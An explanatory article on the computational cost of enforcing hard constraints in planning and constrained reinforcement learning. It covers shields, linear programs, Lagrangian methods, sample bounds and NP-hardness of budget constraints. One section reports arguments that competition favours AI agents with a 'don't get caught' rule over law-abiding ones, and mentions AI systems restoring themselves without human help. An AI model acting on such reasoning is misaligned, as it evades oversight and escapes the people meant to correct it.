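# The computational cost of enforcing hard constraints at every decision in planning and safe reinforcement learning

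## What a hard constraint is and where its cost is paid

A hard constraint is a condition that an agent must satisfy on every run, regardless of bad luck or how much reward it could gain by breaking it. An agent here is any program that picks actions one after another, such as a delivery drone's controller or software that books travel. Planning and reinforcement learning are two branches of computer science that study how agents choose actions. In planning, the agent uses a model of its surroundings to compute a good course of action. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Both fields can enforce hard constraints, but every method takes computation. The amount depends on the method, the number of actions and rules, how far ahead the agent has to look, and whether most of the computation was done before the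 agent started.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model in both fields is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone that delivers packages in a town drawn as a grid. Each cell is a state, and the actions are moves north, east, south and west. Because of wind, a drone that flies north from 4A reaches 4B with some probability *p* and otherwise drifts into 5B, where there is a building. The drone gets a reward for arriving and a small penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the odds from 4A are the same however the drone got there.

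A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy π by the total reward it collects on average over a task. Leaving out the discount that often shrinks later rewards, the score for a task of *H* decisions is

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

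Solving an ordinary MDP means finding the policy with the highest score. A constrained MDP also assigns a cost *c* to each action in each state, and solving it means finding the highest-scoring policy that keeps the cost within a limit *b*. There may be several costs, each with its own limit.

### What the limit applies to

"Within a limit" can mean different things, and Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations. The table gives five basic kinds, each with an example about a van driver. In the table, *U* is a set of unsafe states.

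| Kind of constraint | Everyday example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | No U-turns on the ring road | c(s, a) ≤ b at every step of every run |
| Forbidden state | Never stop on a level crossing | No state in U at any step of any run |
| Budget on a running total | Tolls may never pass £40 in a day | c₁ + … + c_h ≤ b after every step h of every run |
| Limit on an average | Tolls may average £40 a day | E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ b |
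| Limit on a probability | At most a 1% chance of missing the ferry | P(some state is in U) ≤ b |

The U-turn, the level crossing and the daily toll budget are hard constraints. The budget is also an anytime constraint, so the running total may not exceed it at any point in any run. The constraints on the average and the probability allow some breaches. A driver who pays nothing on half the days and £80 on the other half meets the £40 average exactly but exceeds the daily budget on half the days.

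Some of these conditions can be converted into one another. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once in a run cannot exceed the average number of steps per run spent in unsafe states, so a policy that keeps the average at 0.01 also keeps the probability at 1% or less. Wachi and colleagues explain that researchers limit the average because a limit on the probability is hard to handle directly. The limit on the average is stricter than necessary, since a run that spends five steps in unsafe states counts five times. A limit of zero on the average is a hard constraint, because the number of unsafe steps in one run cannot be negative and so cannot offset unsafe steps in another.

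A hard constraint removes an action from the agent's options, whereas a penalty, however large, only lowers the action's score. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent that gives fixed weights to a task and to a rule of conduct, and chooses between them according to the resulting scores. If the task has any positive weight, raising its value eventually pushes the probability of the task action towards one, even in situations where people never reward that action. Removing the action prevents this, but experience then cannot correct a prohibition that was mistaken from the start.

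Hard guarantees also require more knowledge of the system. Some methods put safety into the reward, or into a constrained optimisation, and let the agent learn it from experience. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class these methods as soft because the agent may violate safety constraints early in training and there is no formal guarantee that it won't do so later. A hard guarantee needs a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, and extra computation can't make up for the lack of one.

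### Why checking the present action is not enough

Suppose the van has £12 left in its toll budget and reaches a bridge to an island. The toll is £8 each way, the bridge is the only way off the island, and the van must be back at the depot by evening. Crossing leaves £4, so the driver will have to either exceed the budget or miss the deadline. The mistake was the first crossing, but a check that only compared its toll with the remaining budget would have allowed it.

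The drone can get into the same trouble in cell 4A. The cell contains no building, so moving there breaks no rule, but the wind can then carry the drone into the building at 5B whether it flies north or east, the two moves the example considers there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls such states "dangerous" and defines them recursively. An unsafe state is dangerous, and so is any state where, whatever the agent does, some response of the environment leads to a dangerous state. The remaining states form the safe set, from which the agent can obey the constraints forever.

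Krasowski and colleagues turn this into a test for actions. An action passes only if every state it might lead to obeys the rules and has at least one action that passes. (The final state only has to obey the rules, since no decision follows it.) An agent that starts in a state with a passing action can therefore keep choosing passing actions until the task ends. In practice, the test may reject some safe actions, as long as it never passes an unsafe one. This allows a coarser model that needs less computation to replace an exact one, though the agent loses some options.

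### Before deployment, in memory, at each decision

One way to run the test is to compute the safe set in advance. The method in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, adding dangerous states until it finds no more. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves. The time per state is small, but the number of states can be very large. The best current methods can handle billions of states, and real applications may require far more. Designers can reduce the number by leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination.

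Storing the result in a table with one bit for each action in each state takes 1.25 megabytes for a million states and ten actions, and 1.25 gigabytes for a billion states. Budgets make the table larger because the state has to include the money already spent. A van with £12 left may take actions that a van with £4 left at the same junction may not. Adding the information needed to check a constraint to the state is called state augmentation. With 1,000 junctions and a £40 toll budget spent in whole pounds, the van has 41,000 states instead of 1,000. A second budget of the same size raises this to 1,681,000.

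The rest is the per-decision cost, which is the computation needed to enforce constraints each time the agent picks an action. This is a lookup if the table exists. Otherwise, the agent has to predict where an action might lead, perhaps several steps ahead, and check that the prediction ends somewhere safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that in complex situations with little time, working out the whole set of safe actions can take too long, which leaves a ready-made failsafe action as the only feasible replacement for an unsafe one. Methods differ in when they do the computation. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, often relies on work done in advance, while many safety filters, which change a proposed continuous action as little as needed, solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

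Planning in general involves the same tradeoff. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post on how AI systems separate goals from reasoning, points out that full planning at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, so engineers move that computation into training a policy once. This makes the system less flexible, because a policy trained for one reward may be bad for another. A precomputed safe set is similarly inflexible, because engineers have to recompute it if a rule changes.

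Let *T* be the number of decisions over the whole deployment. Then

$$\text{total cost} = C_{\text{advance}} + T\,(C_{\text{choose}} + C_{\text{check}})$$

$$\text{overhead ratio} = \frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{choose}}}$$

The overhead ratio is the time spent enforcing the constraints at each decision divided by the time needed to choose an action without them. It excludes computation done in advance, which adds less time per decision the longer the system is used. An hour of such computation averages 3.6 seconds per decision over a thousand decisions and 3.6 milliseconds over a million. The ratio also depends heavily on how long it takes to choose an action. A one-millisecond check has a ratio of 10 with a small controller that takes a tenth of a millisecond, and 0.001 with a large model that takes a second. The ratio can therefore fall even as the checks get slower, if choosing an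 action slows by a larger factor.

AI safety researchers use a broader notion, the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra burden of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, including developers' time, extra computation and lost performance. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the tax on development from the tax on running the system, and expresses lost performance as the percentage of extra computation needed to recover it. Always generating two answers and keeping the better one is a tax of 100%. Generating four answers on a tenth of all tasks adds 30% (Leike's figure of 40% includes the answer that the system would have produced anyway). This measure is similar to the overhead ratio, but it counts the computation needed to recover lost performance rather than the computation used for checking.

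### How costs grow

Besides *T*, five letters describe the size of a problem. *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is the number of decisions in one task, *k* is the look-ahead depth, and *m* is the number of constraints. A van that makes 50 decisions a day for 1,000 days has *H* = 50 and *T* = 50,000.

Computation grows polynomially if it is bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. If it is proportional to *S*², doubling the number of states quadruples it. That increase can be a problem, but it is predictable, and a faster computer can handle considerably larger problems. Computation grows exponentially if each unit added to the size multiplies it. An agent that examines every sequence of *k* actions must examine *A*ᵏ sequences. With ten actions, that is a thousand sequences at depth three, a million at depth six and a trillion at depth twelve. At a million sequences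 per second, a single decision at depth twelve takes more than eleven days, and a computer ten times as fast could search only one step deeper in the same time. The number of states in the toll example also grew exponentially in *m*, since each new budget multiplied it by 41.

NP-hardness is a property of a problem rather than of any particular method for solving it. Suppose a van has a weight limit and the parcels have different weights and values, and we ask whether some load within the limit is worth at least £1,000. Checking a proposed load only requires adding up its weights and values, but finding one is harder because each extra parcel doubles the number of possible loads. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can verify in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem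 in NP, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many practical instances may still be easy. It also does not determine when the computation happens. A designer can solve an NP-hard problem once, before deployment, and give the agent a policy that needs only one lookup per decision.

### Cost and competition between agents

These growth rates bear on an argument about which goals AI systems will end up with. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. In the strong form given by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Orthogonality Thesis*, such an agent presents no difficulty beyond the computational tractability of its goal. The philosopher Nick Land objects that selection favours intelligence that improves itself over intelligence that serves an outside goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection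 Pressure*, a LessWrong essay of April 2026, builds on Land's objection. It argues that a system must spend computation to keep a fixed goal intact as its understanding of the world changes, and may lose to rivals that do not. The essay uses the example of a goal of making paperclips and offers no measurements, but its reasoning would extend to hard constraints. If constraints take more computation per decision as agents grow, competition could favour agents whose goals carry fewer of them. A small difference may be enough, since Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

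A hard constraint may also put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, even if checking it takes no computation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects agents with a rule never to break the law to do worse, in general, than agents with a rule not to get caught, because the second kind have more options. Such a disadvantage need not be decisive. In the model of Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, AI systems that share the same technology can fail together, and people may prefer to restore the ones that have benefited them. Selection can then favour helpful behaviour even though it slows the systems' reproduction in normal times. The advantage disappears if people cannot identify the helpful systems accurately enough, or if AI systems become able to restore themselves without human help.

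## Constraints on averages, solved before the agent acts

Enforcing a limit on an average takes almost no computation while the agent is running. The designer solves one optimisation problem in advance, and the agent then looks up its actions in a table that already satisfies the limit. Individual runs may still exceed the limit.

### A linear program over visit frequencies

Suppose the van may spend an average of £40 a day on tolls. Searching for a good policy junction by junction is awkward, because the value of a turn at one junction depends on how often the van gets there, which depends on its turns everywhere else. The standard method, which Altman (1999) presents in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead searches for the occupancy measure, a table showing how often the agent takes each action in each state.

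The usual version discounts the future, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value, with γ slightly below 1. For a policy π the entries are

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one, so each entry is a share of the agent's discounted time. The average reward per decision is the sum of *r*(*s*,*a*)*x*(*s*,*a*) over the table, and the average cost is the same sum with *c* in place of *r*.

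Some tables of shares are impossible, since the van can't spend its day at a junction that no road leads to. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, derives the condition that rules these out. The agent is in state *s* either because it started there, with probability μ(*s*), or because it took some action *a′* in some state *s′* one step earlier and landed in *s*. The time spent in each state must therefore match the time that flows into it. Adding the reward and the limits gives the full problem:

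$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\ & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s\\
& \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le b_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,m
\end{aligned}$$

Here each limit *b*ᵢ applies to an average per decision. The objective and constraints are all sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) gives its size as *S* × *A* unknowns and *S* + *m* rows. To recover the policy, the designer divides the value of each unknown by the total for its state. If the van spends 2% of its time at a junction and 1.5% turning left there, it should turn left three times in four.

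With 1,000 junctions and four exits from each, the van's program has 4,000 unknowns and 1,001 rows. A second toll limit adds one row, whereas each hard daily budget multiplied the number of states by 41. The blog post proves that any policy, even one that depends on its whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state, so adding the money spent to the state cannot improve any average. If the task has a fixed length, the time left does matter, and the program in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) has separate unknowns for each time step. A day of 50 decisions then needs 200,000 unknowns, but the program can still be solved in polynomial time.

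### At most one random draw per decision

The smallest interesting case has a single state and two actions. The fast action has reward 1 and cost 1, the slow action has reward 0.4 and cost 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.3. The only unknowns are the fractions of the time the policy picks each action, which add up to one. Since fast has the higher reward, the best policy picks it as often as the limit allows, which is 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Always picking fast would break the limit, and always picking slow would give an average reward of only 0.4.

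Larger problems need little randomness. If the linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of rows, *S* + *m*. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one non-zero unknown, for its first action. That leaves at most *m* for additional actions, so the policy randomises in at most *m* states. Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate this result from Altman's book for discounted rewards, and Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proves the same bound for long-run averages. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, extend the discounted result to infinitely many states that can be numbered one by one.

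The agent therefore stores one action per state and at most *m* extra entries. Each decision takes one look-up, plus one random draw in the few states with extra entries. The van does 50,000 look-ups over 50,000 decisions, the same number as without a toll limit, and adding more limits does not make any look-up slower. Small changes to the limit also require little computation. Zadorojniy and Shwartz show that, with one constraint, only the odds of the single random choice have to change over a range of limits. In the example, tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the share of fast actions to 20% and the reward to 0.52.

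The agent can also do all its randomising at the start, by drawing one deterministic policy and following it from then on. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that with *m* limits, a mixture of at most *m* + 1 such policies is enough, and that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) reduces this number by counting only the limits that restrict the best policy.

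### Prices in place of limits

Writing out the linear program requires the transition probabilities and a list of all the states. The Lagrangian method avoids the list by putting a price λ on each unit of cost. With *V*ᵣ and *V*꜀ for a policy's total reward and total cost, and *b* for the limit on the total, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(V_c(\pi) - b)\big]$$

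The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) alternates between two steps. It first holds the penalty weight λ fixed and solves an ordinary MDP with reward *r* − λ*c*, which any standard solver can handle. It then raises λ if the resulting policy exceeds the limit on *c* and lowers λ if the policy is below the limit. After many rounds, it outputs a mixture that weights the policies from all rounds equally.

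Finding the right penalty λ and keeping only the policy the solver returns for it can fail. In the one-state example, fast is worth 1 − λ and slow is worth 0.4. The solver always picks fast when λ is below 0.6 and always picks slow when λ is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 the two tie, so the solver may return either the 30% policy or "always fast". The blog post explains that, in general, the right penalty makes the correct policy optimal but can also make policies that break the limit optimal. Mixing the policies from all rounds solves the problem, whereas keeping only the last round's policy would give either "always fast" or "always slow". Each fast round overshoots the limit by 0.7 and raises the penalty, each slow round undershoots by 0.3 and lowers it, and the two balance when 30% of the rounds are fast.

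After training, the agent draws one of the stored policies and runs it without using the Lagrange multipliers or checking the constraints, so extra constraints add work only during training. The method also extends to problems with too many states to list. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume that rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on *d* known features of each state and action. The amount of data the method needs then grows with *d*², regardless of the number of states.

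### What an average lets through

Over ten decisions, an average cost of 0.3 corresponds to three fast actions. But the policy in the example draws afresh each time, and the number of fast actions varies from run to run:

$$P(\text{more than 3 fast}) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{10}{i}\,0.3^i\,0.7^{10-i} \approx 0.35$$

The agent meets the limit on the average exactly but still picks fast more than three times in about 35% of runs. This happens more often in longer runs. The agent exceeds 30 fast actions in about 45% of runs of a hundred decisions, and 300 in about 48% of runs of a thousand. The overshoot shrinks as a share of the run, which may be enough when the limit is meant to control a fuel bill, but not when exceeding it means running out of fuel.

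Drawing one policy at random at the start of each run gives a different pattern with the same averages. In 30% of runs all ten actions are fast, and in the rest none are. Both patterns have the same occupancy measure, so they correspond to the same solution of the linear program.

Lowering the limit on the average makes breaches rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it reduces reward. If the agent picks fast only 10% of the time, it still exceeds three fast actions in about 1.3% of runs, and its average reward falls to 0.46. An agent that counted its fast actions and stopped picking fast after the third would earn the full 0.58 and never exceed the limit. But it would have to carry the count in its state, which adds computation that limits on averages avoid.

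### The data needed to learn

When the designer does not know the transition probabilities, the agent has to estimate them, and ensuring compliance then takes extra samples even when the constraint is on an average. Vaswani and colleagues count the simulator calls needed to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best, where each call returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. In a discounted problem, 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon *H*, since rewards much further ahead than that hardly count.

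If the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, about *SAH*³/ε² samples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is the same as for a problem with no constraint. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the Slater constant, the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit on the total. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of *H*²/ζ² in the worst case.

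The factor comes from a safety margin. The algorithm solves a slightly stricter problem so that errors in the estimates don't push the true average over the limit. Each unit of margin reduces the reward by λ, which can be as high as roughly *H*/ζ. To keep the loss below ε, the margin can then be only about εζ/*H*, so the estimates have to be *H*/ζ times as accurate. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes (*H*/ζ)² times as many samples.

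In the one-state example, always picking slow stays 0.3 below the limit at every decision, so the margin ζ is 0.3*H* and the factor is about 11. A limit of 0.03 would raise the factor to about 1,100. A limit of zero on an average amounts to a hard constraint, but it leaves no margin and makes the bound infinite, so these guarantees do not extend to hard constraints. Even "exact" compliance applies only to the average, and only with high probability over the samples.

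The gap between approximate and exact compliance appears in other settings too. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains the same two growth rates for an agent that must learn by exploring because it has no simulator to query. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) consider average reward without discounting and find that exact compliance multiplies the data needed by 1/ζ², with ζ now measured per decision.

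Several constraints raise the bounds further. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the method of Vaswani and colleagues to *m* limits:

| Requirement | Samples that suffice | Factor over no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
| One limit, breach of up to ε | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
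| One limit, no breach | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | H²/ζ² |
| m limits, breaches of up to ε | mSAH³/ε² | m |
| m limits, no breach | m³SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | m³H²/ζ² |

Ten limits thus require ten times as much data as one if small breaches are acceptable, and a thousand times as much if they are not. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the cubic dependence on *m* may be an artefact of the proof. An earlier algorithm by Bai and co-authors needs data proportional to *m* rather than *m*³, but to *H*⁶ rather than *H*⁵. Judging by the formulas, the newer bound is lower only when *m*² is less than *H*. In both cases the data is needed only for learning, which happens once, however long the agent then runs.

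### Why a policy without randomness is hard to find

Random choices are unwelcome in some applications. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and according to the blog post, random decisions are hard to explain to customers. A deterministic policy avoids this by fixing one action for each state. But *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proved that finding the best deterministic policy under limits on discounted averages is NP-hard.

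The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic NP-hard question: given a map of one-way streets, is there a round trip that passes through every junction exactly once? *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) contains a short version that needs only one cost limit. A van earns 1 each time it leaves the depot, and γ is ½. Under a deterministic policy it either never comes back, for a total of 1, or drives the same loop for ever. A loop of *n* moves earns

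$$1 + 2^{-n} + 2^{-2n} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-2^{-n}}$$

so shorter loops earn more. Now let each departure also cost 1, and ask for a total reward of at least *v* and a total cost of at most *v*, where *v* is the value of a loop as long as the number of junctions. With four junctions *v* is 16/15. A loop of three junctions costs 8/7, which is too much, and a van that never returns earns too little. Only a tour of all four junctions passes both tests, so a fast method for this question would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

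Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach *v* without a tour, for example by mixing a loop that is too short with a route that never returns. In the linear program, deterministic policies are the corners of the region that the balance equations allow, and a cost limit usually cuts through the region between corners. The best point on the cut is easy to find, but the best original corner that meets the limit is hard to find because 1,000 junctions with four exits each allow 4¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. McMahan gives a polynomial-time method for finding a deterministic policy that comes close to the best one.

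For a single limit on a long-run average, Ross found that the agent can also avoid random draws by following a fixed rotation. In the one-state example, it can pick fast three times in every ten decisions and slow the other seven. The agent needs a counter to keep its place in the cycle, whereas the best deterministic policy, once found, needs only a look-up.

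## Budgets that may never be exceeded

An agent that keeps count of what it spends can stay within a budget on every run, but the count enlarges its state. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the first formal study of such budgets in constrained MDPs. With *b* for the budget, their anytime constraint is

$$P_\pi\left(c_1 + \dots + c_h \le b \ \text{ for every } h = 1,\dots,H\right) = 1$$

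The total cost must stay within the budget after every step, not just at the end. This matters when some steps have negative cost, such as refueling a car, because a plan could end within the budget even if the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

### Why the agent has to track its spending

Suppose the van has a toll budget of £40. It first passes a toll gate that charges either £40 or nothing, with equal probability, and then reaches a bridge that costs £40 and leads to a delivery worth £100. A driver who remembers the gate's charge can cross the bridge only when the gate was free, earning £50 on average without ever exceeding the budget. A policy that depends only on the current junction must treat both cases the same way. If it ever crosses, some runs cost £80, so it must never cross and earns nothing. McMahan and Zhu use an example of this form to prove that ignoring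 past spending can lose any amount of reward, because the delivery can be worth any amount.

Limiting average spending does not keep every run within budget. If tolls may average £40, the van can cross half the time whatever the gate charged. It earns the same £50 but goes over budget in a quarter of runs, spending £80. Lowering the limit to £20 prevents this only because it stops the van from ever crossing. The same difficulty affects any safety rule that depends only on the current state and action. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which two routes lead to the same state, one free and the other using up the whole budget.

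McMahan and Zhu prove, however, that the agent can follow the best compliant policy using only the current state, the step and the total budget used so far, rather than its full history. The order in which it used the budget doesn't affect how much remains.

The agent also doesn't need to choose actions at random, although the best policy under a limit on an average often has to. If a randomised policy stays within the budget on every run, every action it might draw is safe. The designer can therefore replace each draw with the best of those actions, and the new policy will still stay within the budget and earn at least as much reward.

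### Turning the problem into an ordinary MDP

McMahan and Zhu's method is a reduction, meaning that it rewrites the constrained problem as one that standard solvers already handle. It has three steps:

1. List every pair of a state and a running total that the agent could reach. The list starts with the initial state and a total of zero. From each pair, the designer considers every action whose possible costs all fit within the budget, and adds the pairs that could follow.
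2. Delete from each pair the actions that do not fit. If an action might cost £5 or £10 and only £8 is left, it goes.
3. Solve what remains as an ordinary MDP, working backwards from the last step.

Writing *C* for the running total, the last step computes

$$V_h(s,C) = \max_{a\ \text{affordable at}\ (s,C)} \Big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s',\,C+c)\big] \Big)$$

where *V* is the best average reward still to come. It is zero after the final step and −∞ wherever no affordable action remains.

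Suppose an agent is loading a van that can carry 8 kg. Three parcels arrive one at a time, and the agent loads or leaves each one. They weigh 3, 4 and 5 kg and are worth £30, £50 and £60. There is one state and two actions, and the running total is the weight on board.

| Weight on board | Before the 3 kg parcel | Before the 4 kg parcel | Before the 5 kg parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | £90 (load) | £60 (leave) | £60 (load) |
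| 3 kg | – | £60 (leave) | £60 (load) |
| 4 kg | – | – | £0 (too heavy to load) |
| 7 kg | – | – | £0 (too heavy to load) |

The designer fills in the rows from left to right by finding which weights can occur, and fills in the values from right to left. With 3 kg on board, loading the 4 kg parcel would earn £50 but leave no room for the 5 kg parcel, so skipping it is better. The best plan loads the 3 kg and 5 kg parcels for £90.

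Deleting unaffordable actions does not by itself prevent dead ends. The van has £12 left and the bridge to the island costs £8, so step 2 keeps the crossing. Step 3 rules it out if the designer gives a value of −∞ to any day that ends away from the depot. Every plan from the island with £4 left ends that way, so the crossing also has a value of −∞. This also works when the outcome is uncertain, because an average that includes −∞ with any positive probability is −∞.

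McMahan and Zhu prove that if every state has an action whose cost is always zero, there are no dead ends, meaning that every pair on the list belongs to some compliant policy. The agent can then comply without planning, by comparing each action's largest possible cost with what is left of each budget. This takes at most *A* × *m* comparisons per decision, and planning is needed only to raise the reward.

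### Why exact planning is NP-hard

Choosing which parcels to load under a weight limit is the knapsack problem, and any instance of it can be turned into a planning problem with a budget. Each parcel becomes a step, its value the reward for loading it, its weight the cost, and the weight limit the budget. A policy that stays within budget can earn at least *v* exactly when a load worth at least *v* fits. Randomising does not help, because for any randomised policy that stays within budget, some deterministic policy also stays within it and earns at least as much. McMahan and Zhu conclude that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and no uncertainty.

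The linear program for budgets that limit average spending does not work here either, because the best achievable reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. If the only bridge to a reward costs £40 to cross, lowering the budget from £40 to £39.99 puts that reward out of reach.

With two budgets, even finding a compliant policy is NP-hard. Suppose an agent must load every parcel on either the left or the right side of a van, and each side has a budget of half the total weight. Parcels of 3, 4, 5 and 6 kg can be split into 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. If the 6 kg parcel weighed 8 kg instead, each side could carry 10 kg, and no split would work. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, and a fast method for finding compliant policies would solve it.

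This also rules out efficient approximation methods that keep within both budgets. A method that guaranteed even 1% of the best reward would have to return a compliant policy whenever one existed, and finding such a policy is already hard. With a single budget, a designer can work backwards to compute the policy that uses the least of it, then check whether that policy fits. This doesn't work with two budgets, because the policy that uses the least of the left side's budget puts every parcel on the right. The proof depends on the agent having to place every parcel. If it may leave parcels behind without penalty, an empty van complies, and the only difficulty is earning a good reward.

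### Counting the running totals

McMahan and Zhu measure how hard a particular problem is by counting its running totals. Let *D* be the largest number of distinct totals that can occur at any one step, counting combinations if there are several budgets, and let *n* be the largest number of different costs that one action can have at one step. Then

$$\text{planning time} = O(H S^2 A\, n D), \qquad \text{storage} = O(H S D)$$

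Each of the *H* steps has up to *SD* pairs of a state and a total. Each pair has up to *A* actions, and each action can lead to up to *nS* new pairs.

The amount of computation therefore depends on *D*. Suppose the agent can pay or decline a charge at each step, and the charges start at £1 and double each time. Every set of payments gives a different total, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible totals after 15 steps and more than a billion after 30. If each step instead costs a whole number of pounds from £0 to £10, many sets of payments share a total, so there are at most 151 totals after 15 steps (£0 to £150) and 301 after 30. With three such budgets, there are up to 151³ combinations of totals after 15 steps, or about 3.4 million.

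McMahan and Zhu give a general bound. If a computer needs *q* bits to store each cost, then

$$D \le \left(2^{\,q+1} H\right)^m$$

For a fixed number of budgets and costs with few digits, planning therefore takes polynomial time despite the NP-hardness, because hard knapsack problems need weights with many digits. McMahan and Zhu note that the method is polynomial on any real computer, since real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. Even so, with 32-bit costs, the bound for a single budget is about 8.6 billion times *H*, and they acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when *q* or *m* is large.

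The choice of unit can matter as much as the number of budgets. A £40 budget has 41 possible totals when counted in whole pounds and 4,001 when counted in pence. Three such budgets have 68,921 combinations in pounds and about 64 billion in pence.

Once the plan exists, each decision takes little computation. The agent looks up the action for the current step, state and totals, then adds the new costs to the totals. The table shows the van with 1,000 junctions, 50 decisions a day and separate £40 budgets in whole pounds.

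| Budgets (*m*) | Combinations of totals (*D*) | Entries to store (*HSD*) | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 2.05 million | 1 look-up, 1 addition |
| 2 | 1,681 | 84 million | 1 look-up, 2 additions |
| 3 | 68,921 | 3.4 billion | 1 look-up, 3 additions |
| 5 | 116 million | 5.8 trillion | 1 look-up, 5 additions |

The work per decision grows linearly with the number of budgets, *m*, while the work of planning and the storage required grow exponentially. An agent with five budgets could easily keep up at run time, but its table might be impractical to build.

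If the budget resets every day, the designer can compute the table once and reuse it every day of the deployment. If a single budget covers the whole deployment, *H* equals *T* and the table must cover every step. With whole-number costs and a budget that grows in proportion to *T*, the number of possible cost totals also grows with *T*, so planning time grows with *T*².

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) reports steeper growth in computation for an agent that learns as it acts. The constraint is on a long-run average, so it permits some overspending, but the agent still tracks a running total, in steps of 1/√*T* for a run of *T* decisions. The total can take about 4*T*^(3/2) values, and the computation over the whole run is O(*S*²*AT*^(5/2)). Doubling the length of the run therefore multiplies the average computation per decision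 by about 2.8. The data needed grows less than the computation because the costs are known in advance, so the agent can predict how each action changes the total and has to learn only how the original states change.

### Rounding the totals

McMahan and Zhu's approximation shrinks *D* by rounding each cost down to a multiple of some unit before adding it to the total. Each step's rounding error is less than one unit, so the agent underestimates its total cost by less than *H* units over the task. With a unit of ε*b*/*H*, the true total stays below *b*(1 + ε) on every run. Rounding down never raises a cost, so every policy that keeps the real budget remains available, and the plan's reward is at least as high as that of the best such policy. If no cost is negative, each budget has at most about *H*/ε rounded totals, however many digits the costs have.

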